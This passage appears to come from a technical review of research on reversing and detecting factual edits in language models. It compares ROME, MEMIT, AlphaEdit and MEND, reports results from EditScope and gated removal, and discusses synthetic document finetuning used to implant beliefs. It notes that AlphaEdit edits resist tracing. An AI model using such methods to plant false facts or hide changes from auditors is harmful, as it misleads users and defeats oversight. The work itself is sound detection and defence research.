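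| Single edits (Youssef and colleagues) | Matches unedited model, one component dropped | Best match | Components dropped for best match | Still gives the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 74.4% | 74.4% | 1 | 0.0% |
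| MEND, GPT-J | 71.0% | 71.0% | 1 | 0.8% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 74.8% | 54 | 1.8% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 54.9% | 33 | 6.1% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | – | 81% | 475 | – |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | – | 64% | 2,162 | – |

The highest result, 94%, comes from the oldest and smallest model. In that model, the strongest component pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama, the similarity was 0.20 for the strongest component and at most 0.37 for the others, so the edit was spread over several components. AlphaEdit's updates were even harder to isolate. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to its null-space projection, which makes an edit less prominent in the strongest components.

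MEMIT's edits were also harder to reverse when it made 1,000 at once. The best match fell to 67% on Mistral and 47% on Qwen, while AlphaEdit's results hardly changed. On a second dataset, built for the study from the knowledge base YAGO, ROME's edits could be reversed about as well as on CounterFact.

The best-match figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the number of components to drop by comparing the results with the unedited model. A defender without that model couldn't know how many to drop. With MEND on GPT-J, dropping two components instead of one cut the match from 71.0% to 11.0%.

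A match also doesn't show that the old fact has returned. An AlphaEdit edit installed "Melbourne" as the place where the writer Concha Espina died. After the edit was removed, Llama wrote that she "passed away at the age of 88", while the unedited model had written "the age of 70". Both answers begin with "the", so the reversal counts as a success by this measure, although neither answer names a place and the ages differ. In another example, a ROME edit had changed the singer Doug Paisley's country of citizenship to Belgium. Removing the edit got rid of "Belgium", but Llama then answered the United States, where the unedited model had answered Canada.

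Better evidence comes from the full set of next-token probabilities. Youssef and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far these were from the unedited model's. After ROME edits, dropping components reduced the divergence from 11.6 to 0.2 on GPT-J and from 9.0 to 1.5 on Qwen. Both models ranking "the" as the most likely next token wouldn't be enough to bring the distributions this close. Removing the edit also left Llama's scores on six tests of general ability about the same.

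AlphaEdit's result on Llama is harder to interpret. The researchers had removed more than half of the 4,096 components in each of the five edited matrices, starting with the strongest, and the model still produced its original next token in 64% of cases. Other layers may hold much of what the model needed to produce that token. Setting the five matrices to zero would test this. If the model still produced the original token about as often, the token's return would be little evidence of what those matrices held.

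### Reading the target from the weights

Youssef and colleagues also tested whether they could identify an edit's target, the answer it installed, from the edited weights. Their method, EditScope, puts an edited matrix into the model, feeds the model five meaningless tokens, and trains one layer to output the target. After training on 600 edited matrices, it predicts the targets of new ones. On ROME edits it was right 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 87% of the time for kinds of fact absent from its training data.

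With AlphaEdit, the trace was right less than 3% of the time. The researchers suggest that AlphaEdit makes the target less dominant in the weights than ROME does. An edit can therefore reliably change a model's answer without making the target easy to read from the matrix, so a failed trace is not evidence that the model has learned the fact more deeply.

### Removing some edits and keeping others

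An edited model may contain useful corrections as well as false claims, and dropping whole components removes both. When Jiang and colleagues dropped whole components from Llama after 100 ROME edits from ZsRE, the model still gave the same next token for only 4% of the edits they wanted to keep. They therefore looked for a way to weaken parts of a component instead of deleting all of it.

Their method keeps the weaker components unchanged and works on the strongest 512, or 256 in GPT-2 XL. Each component is a strength $\sigma_i$ multiplied by two vectors, $a_i$ and $b_i$. The method multiplies every entry of these vectors by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and then restores the vector to its original length:

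$$\tilde a_i = \frac{\lVert a_i\rVert}{\lVert g_i\odot a_i\rVert}\; g_i\odot a_i .$$

Here $g_i$ holds the gates for $a_i$, the vector $b_i$ has its own gates, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Training adjusts the gates so that the model's next-token probabilities for the chosen facts match those of a rough approximation to the unedited model. Dropping all the strongest components produces this approximation. A penalty discourages changes at every token except the last one in the subject's name. Using the method requires knowing which facts to remove, but not which other edits the model contains.

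The gates are trained on reworded versions of the editing prompts, so a good score on reworded prompts could simply reflect that training. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the gates on the exact prompts used to make the edits.

| 50 of 100 ROME edits removed (Jiang and colleagues) | Matches unedited model, reworded prompts | Matches unedited model, exact editing prompts | Other edits unchanged, reworded prompts |
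|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL | 21% → 96% | 0% → 59% | 74% |
| CounterFact, Mistral-7B | 31% → 84% | 5% → 49% | 90% |
| CounterFact, Llama-3-8B | 28% → 76% | 0% → 46% | 84% |
| ZsRE, GPT-2 XL | 6% → 97% | 0% → 71% | 77% |
| ZsRE, Mistral-7B | 39% → 95% | 20% → 80% | 93% |
| ZsRE, Llama-3-8B | 3% → 73% | 3% → 56% | 87% |

They conclude that the method reverses the edited fact itself rather than merely fitting the reworded prompts. Scores on the exact prompts rise substantially, which supports this conclusion. But on CounterFact, about half of the Mistral and Llama outputs still differ from the unedited model's on the prompts that the edits targeted. Some of these outputs may be third answers rather than the edit's target, since the measure doesn't distinguish the two.

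In one of their control experiments, they gated only the vectors $b_i$. Llama's match on CounterFact was then 74% with reworded prompts, almost as good as with the full method, but 12% with the exact editing prompts. An evaluator who used only reworded prompts would have wrongly concluded that most of these edits were gone.

Removal was less successful after AlphaEdit, which changes several layers. On Llama, the match with reworded prompts reached 50% for CounterFact and 41% for ZsRE, and only about half of the other edits stayed unchanged. Jiang and colleagues got similar results by re-editing the same facts, except that re-editing preserved more of the other CounterFact edits.

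Jiang and colleagues found that removing 50 edits usually did more damage to the edits they wanted to keep when they had first made 1,000 edits. In the worst case, after MEMIT edits from ZsRE, Llama matched the unedited model on only 2% of the facts they tried to restore. They suggest that edits share more components as they accumulate, which makes the edits harder to separate.

### What a returning answer shows about belief

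If "Aubert" comes back when someone removes a component, that doesn't show that the model had believed in Aubert all along and that the edit had only covered this up. In the matrix example, the key retrieved 0 for Aubert and 5 for Hind while the edit was in place, so the later layers received no signal for Aubert from the matrix. The old answer still came back because the edited matrix held material that could produce it under different conditions.

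An editor of this kind leaves such material behind by construction. It adds $uv^\top$ to the old weights, and for any input $x$ at right angles to $v$, $v^\top x = 0$ and therefore

$$W'x = Wx + u\,(v^\top x) = Wx.$$

A single ROME edit changes what the matrix does along only one direction out of thousands, so most of what produced the old answer probably remains. Anyone who kept a record of the update $uv^\top$ could subtract it and recover the original matrix exactly, however much the edit had changed the model's behaviour.

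A person's beliefs can work in a similar way. Someone who thinks Aubert discovered 14 Irene, learns that it was Hind, and later forgets the correction may go back to saying Aubert. We wouldn't infer from this that she still believed it was Aubert while she remembered the correction.

Reversing an edit without a saved copy can provide evidence that ordinary questions can't. The two edits in the matrix example retrieve the same values for 14 Irene, but Aubert can be recovered after only one of them. Gu and colleagues suggest that current editors weaken old answers without precisely overwriting them. Successful reversals are consistent with the old answers not being precisely overwritten, but they support this only for the weights. They don't show whether the model would choose the old answer while the edit is in place.

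A failed reversal is also ambiguous. The edit may have erased the old answer, or it may be so spread out that the method can't find it. AlphaEdit did best on Gu and colleagues' choice test and took the most components to reverse, but this is only weak evidence that edits which are harder to reverse change beliefs more deeply. AlphaEdit's null-space projection would make its edits hard to isolate in any case, and neither Youssef and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested RLEdit or UltraEdit, the two editors that did badly on the choice test. A more direct experiment would run the choice test on every edit and then try to reverse it. If the edits that failed the test were easier to reverse than those that passed, even among edits made by the same editor, reversal would become much better evidence about belief.

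### Several rounds on one fact, and SDF

Neither paper tests reversal after repeated edits to the same fact. Their sequential experiments change up to 1,000 different facts, once each. For ROME, we can partly work out what to expect. Suppose someone edits 14 Irene to Hind, then to Harding, then to Hind again. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the desired values for the two men, and each edit uses the same key and meets its target exactly, the three updates add up to

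$$\big[(m_1 - Wk) + (m_2 - m_1) + (m_1 - m_2)\big]v^\top = (m_1 - Wk)\,v^\top.$$

This is the same as the first edit alone. The search might find a slightly different value for Hind the second time, but the total would still be a single product of two vectors. Removing that product should therefore bring back Aubert, and would give no sign that the model had ever answered "Harding". The calculation doesn't apply to AlphaEdit, which changes five layers and protects the keys of earlier edits.

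The two papers don't test SDF either, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves the detection of finetuned edits to future work. SDF's training doesn't force the change into a few strong components. The rank-one version that Slocum and colleagues used to implant a strong belief would be a good first test, since it limits the change in each matrix to the product of two vectors. If removing a few components from that version restored the original belief, an edit could count as deep in their behavioural tests and still be easy to remove.
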